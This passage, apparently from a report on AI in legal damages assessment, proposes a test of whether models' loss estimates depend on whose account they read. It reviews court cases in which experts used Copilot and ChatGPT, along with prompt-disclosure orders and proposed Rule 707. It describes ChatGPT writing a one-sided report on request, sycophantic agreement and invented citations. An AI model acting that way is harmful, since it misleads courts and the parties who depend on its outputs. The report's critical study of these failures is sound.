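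For the café, both accounts would include last year's sales of $300,000, the costs saved by the closure, equal to 60% of sales, and the 10% fall in sales at the comparable café. Under either account, the correct loss for the six months is $108,000. Suppose a model gives an average of $125,000 after reading the owner's account and $101,000 after reading the contractor's. The $24,000 difference comes entirely from presentation. Now suppose both accounts also include proof that the flood caused the comparable café's fall in sales by blocking the road. The correct loss rises to $120,000. If both of the model's averages rise by $12,000, it has responded properly to the new evidence but is still influenced by which side's account it reads.

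The answer on cause could matter more. The owner also claimed $51,542 for regulars who never came back. If the model puts the chance that the flood drove them away at 60% after reading one side's account and 45% after reading the other's, the owner recovers that sum in the first case and nothing in the second.

The facts have to be identical for this comparison to work. If the owner leaves out the comparable café, $120,000 is a reasonable estimate from incomplete information. We would then want the model's response to include a question about how similar businesses did, which is the ability that DLawBench measures. Researchers should test that ability separately, with accounts that omit facts unfavourable to the teller.

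Further versions could isolate the other effects. Changing only "I represent the owner" to "I represent the contractor" would show how much the client's identity influences the model. Giving the model both accounts and swapping their order would show how much position does. As in the experiments on anchoring, each version needs many runs.

None of the studies described here ran this test on damages. Suttle and Lillis had the closest design. They balanced the advocates across the two sides and swapped the order of the parties, but their judges only named a winner. Chen and colleagues already have simulated judgments that award money, so they could compare the sums awarded in each case when the plaintiff was stronger and when the defendant was stronger, without running another trial.

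An expert or claims handler can also try the test on a live case by having a model estimate the loss from each side's account in separate sessions. A large gap between the figures would show that the estimate depends on who described the loss, though matching figures would not prove that the estimate is right.

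## Model-assisted expert evidence in court

We know a good deal about how experts used chatbots in three American cases. One expert used a chatbot to check a sum, another had one write most of a report on an explosion, and a third asked one to confirm an opinion about the design of an axe.

### A sum checked with Copilot

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Jonathan Schopf, a judge in Saratoga County, New York, decided a dispute over a family trust. Michael Weber had died in 2003, leaving assets to a trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The assets included a property on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which Susan kept until she sold it for $485,000 in January 2022. Owen argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money.

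Owen's expert, Charles Ranson, had to describe a but-for world in which she had done so. He assumed a sale in 2004 that left $250,000 after costs, and estimated what that sum would have been worth if invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot. At the hearing he could not recall what he had typed, what sources Copilot had used or how it had produced its answers.

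Schopf himself asked Copilot, on a court computer, for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from December 31, 2004 through January 31, 2021. It gave $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. On two other court computers it gave $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf accepted that the variations were not large but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot's reliability.

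The highest and lowest of the three answers differ by about $2,800, or 0.3%. Three runs are too few to measure properly how much the answers vary between runs, and a gap that small would rarely decide a case. But a fund's past growth is a matter of record, so at most one of the answers can be right, and all three could be wrong by much more than $2,800.

The faults in Ranson's but-for world were much larger:

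- **The starting date.** Schopf found that the trust had no authority over the property until January 2008, more than three years after Ranson's calculation began. At the steady growth of 8.6% a year implied by Copilot's first answer, the later start would lower the total by about $213,000.
- **The missing buyer.** Ranson was not an expert in real estate and had looked at no market data for the island, not even for the financial crisis of 2008–2009. Owen therefore failed to prove that anyone would have bought the property before 2022. If nobody would have, the but-for world is the same as the actual one and the loss is zero.
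- **The real sale.** Ranson's damages report left out the proceeds of the 2022 sale. After closing costs of $38,070 they came to $446,930, about 160 times the gap between Copilot's answers.
- **The investment.** Ranson picked the Vanguard fund as a stand-in. Schopf thought the funds the trust actually held would have been a better guide. Ranson's figures also appeared to leave out taxes and fund fees.

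Using Ranson's own report, Schopf calculated that keeping and then selling the property had earned the trust a net profit of $174,077.76. He found no breach of duty, so Owen would have lost even with an accurate estimate of damages.

As evidence about models, the case shows only that Copilot gave slightly inconsistent answers in 2024 to one question about compound growth. Even if it had given the same correct answer every time, that answer would have rested on Ranson's assumptions about a sale in 2004 that the trust could not have made. Because Ranson could not recall his prompt, we can't tell whether Copilot had enough information to question those assumptions.

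### "Show how 3M is 0% at fault"

On January 24, 2020, propylene gas exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, killing two workers and a nearby resident, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (2025). The gas had leaked from a hose and ignited when a worker turned on a light. Jones (2025) reports in *Jury awards $38 million to 5 victims* that the factory's gas detection system was not working, so nobody was warned.

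3M was responsible for inspecting that system. At a trial in April 2026, the plaintiffs argued that 3M had not made sure the alarms worked, while 3M blamed the factory's "culture of carelessness" (Martínez, 2026, *3M's Disputed Role In Factory Explosion Heard By Texas Jury*). Both could be true, because there would have been no gas if the hose had been sound, and the workers might still have left before anyone touched the light if the alarm had worked. An expert would need to consider whether 3M did its work properly, whether a working alarm would have prevented the harm, and how 3M's fault compared with the factory's.

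Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering, 3M's expert in a later trial, told ChatGPT what conclusion to reach. In prompts quoted by Koebler (2026) in the 404 Media article *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, he asked for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M", which should "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding". According to Irish Legal News, he also asked ChatGPT to show how well his background suited him to give the opinion.

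The prompts came out by accident, after one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked like a chatbot's work, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). The lawyers were deposing Autenrieth, or questioning him under oath before trial, and the deposition stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of chats. In one, he had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" That question is awkward to explain in a case about gas detection, though an expert might ask it about a familiar device to test the chatbot.

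Autenrieth, an expert witness for 3M, charged $90,000 for a 30-page report, large parts of which were identical to ChatGPT's first output. 3M tried to have him disqualified, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand instead. He admitted that ChatGPT had created most of the report but stood by his credentials. The plaintiffs said ChatGPT had created more than 80% of it, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (September 18, 2026). Their lawyers also claimed that he had designed the report to favour 3M.

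On August 10, 2026, the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 plaintiffs (ABC13 Houston, *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million*, 2026). It assigned 30% of the responsibility to 3M, according to Arnold & Itkin, a law firm for the plaintiffs (*Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion*, 2026). 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

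Other juries had already disagreed widely about the same explosion, so the chats may not explain the verdict. In June 2025 one jury awarded $37.9 million to five victims in a case against 3M and another company. *Jury Awards $118M for Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion* (Shrake, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a second jury found 3M 49% responsible and awarded more than $118 million to seven victims. *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (Martínez, 2026) reports that on May 7, 2026, a third jury cleared 3M in a case brought by business and property owners.

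The juries heard different plaintiffs and may have heard different evidence, but a benchmark that took its answer from a single verdict would have marked "0% at fault" as correct in May and wrong in August. The May verdict doesn't make Autenrieth's report reliable. If an expert fixes the percentage before the analysis begins, the report can't help a jury choose between zero and 49%, whichever is right.

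The case shows that ChatGPT would write a one-sided report when asked, much as the models in Cho and colleagues' experiment wrote summaries for one party. This isn't quite sycophancy, because the user openly asked for an argument. The case also doesn't show what ChatGPT would have concluded from the inspection records without that instruction. Autenrieth, not ChatGPT, decided to present the report as an independent opinion.

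### An opinion confirmed with ChatGPT

Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) describes *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a federal case in New York. The head of an axe came off its handle and injured the plaintiff's nose and eye, and he sued the seller, arguing that the axe's design was defective. His expert proposed an alternative design and used ChatGPT to confirm it. The seller asked the court to exclude his testimony as unreliable, and the court refused.

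The important difference from the 3M case is that this expert had formed the opinion before using ChatGPT. The court recognized the danger that experts would substitute ready-made answers for their own judgment, but did not think this one had. It did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers about axes were reliable. The ruling allowed a jury to hear the expert, and the defendant could still challenge the opinion at trial.

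ChatGPT's agreement probably added little to the opinion. The plaintiff's case depends on a but-for question, whether the head would have stayed on with the alternative design. A chatbot can repeat the usual advice about fixing a head to a handle even if it has no information about why this one came off. It may also agree because the question reveals which answer the user wants, as the experiments on sycophancy suggest. A more useful check would be to describe the accident in a fresh session, without mentioning the proposed design, and ask what could have prevented it.

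### Disclosing the prompts

Courts have begun to require experts to disclose how they used a chatbot. Judge Schopf held that lawyers must reveal the use of AI before they introduce AI-generated evidence. Other judges need not follow his ruling because it came from a trial court, and some lawyers doubt that AI needs its own rule. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, treats disclosure as an ordinary part of explaining one's method. An expert who computes investment returns in a spreadsheet would probably have to hand it over so that the other side could check the assumptions. On this view, an expert who uses a chatbot for the same calculation should hand over the questions they asked it.

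In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, to disclose its expert's GPT-4o prompts. The group is suing over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, worked with an assistant and used the model as what she called a "sieve" to find relevant documents. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first such order by a federal court.

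District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November 2026 and set a deadline of December 18. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he held that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions, so they must be disclosed with her report under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts in this case.

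The same reasoning would apply if the flooded café's expert had a model pick out the useful files, although Oreskes's evidence isn't about damages. A model that skipped the comparable café's accounts would do the same harm as a one-sided summary.

The other side may not be able to discover such an omission from the prompts alone. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* notes that the May order covered prompts and queries but not every output. Since a model may answer the same prompt differently, the opposing expert could rerun the prompts and get a different set of documents. An expert who expects to defend the work should also save the outputs, the name of the model and the date.

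More disclosure would also give researchers better evidence. An expert's use of a chatbot now usually becomes public because something went wrong or an opponent got suspicious. We don't know how many experts use chatbots without trouble, or how many make mistakes nobody notices, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often the practice fails.

### A method others can check

An expert's method must be sound as well as disclosed. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. New York's state courts use the older *Frye* standard, which requires that experts in the field generally accept the method. Ranson insisted that his field accepted using chatbots for expert reports, but he couldn't name a publication that supported him.

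New York's highest court accepted DNA analysis software only after a hearing at which experts explained its mathematics and cited peer-reviewed articles. Schopf held that AI-generated evidence should go through a similar hearing. Software must also suit the particular case, so testing it in general isn't enough. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) quotes a ruling under Rule 702 that rejected an expert's "own untested conclusion" that his model could reliably be applied to the facts.

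An expert can use a chatbot in a repeatable method even if it doesn't return the same number each time. Ranson could have had Copilot help build a spreadsheet from the fund's published returns. The spreadsheet would have given the same total on all three court computers, and Schopf could have changed the starting date to 2008 and seen the effect, though Ranson would still have needed evidence of a buyer.

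The expert also has to understand the opinion and hold it as his or her own. A forensic accountant writing for AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' organisation, compares a chatbot to junior staff, whose work an expert may rely on but has to verify and be able to explain under questioning. Ranson could not explain what Copilot had done, and Autenrieth had left most of the writing to ChatGPT.

Courts have punished even well-qualified experts for failing to verify what they submit. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general defended a law against political deepfakes with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that Hancock drafted the declaration with the help of a language model, and that it cited two nonexistent articles and misattributed a third. The judge excluded his testimony (Brewster, *Egregious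 Errors in Expert Evidence*).

In 2026 a similar failure helped end a damages claim by a US Army nurse, who had sued a supplement maker alleging that its products contained amphetamines. According to Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*, a federal judge in Washington disposed of the case after concluding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with false citations generated by a chatbot. The models invented sources in both cases, but neither case shows whether they reasoned correctly about cause. It is much easier to check a citation than a claim about what would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

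### Proposed Rule 707

Suppose the café's owner has no expert, and the bookkeeper tells a federal court that a chatbot estimated the lost profits at $300,000. The bookkeeper admits to not knowing how the chatbot reached that figure. Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, but Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule doesn't clearly cover AI output offered without an expert. The other side can't cross-examine the chatbot, and questioning the bookkeeper would achieve little.

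Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is meant to close this gap. The original version, quoted by Law360, would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if a person giving the same evidence would have to meet them. It would not have changed the result in any of the three main cases, because a human expert gave the opinion in each, and *Weber* and the 3M litigation were also in state courts.

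The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

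Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to explain it. Requiring an expert would protect the café's opponent from an unexplained $300,000 figure, but it might also exclude evidence from a system that independent tests had shown to be reliable. The committee's redraft would ordinarily require an expert but allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires reasonable notice to the other side.

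The committee decided in May 2026 not to send the rule forward. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the fall, and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant because existing rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A federal judge considering the bookkeeper's $300,000 figure in late 2026 would therefore have to decide under the existing rules whether the jury should hear it.
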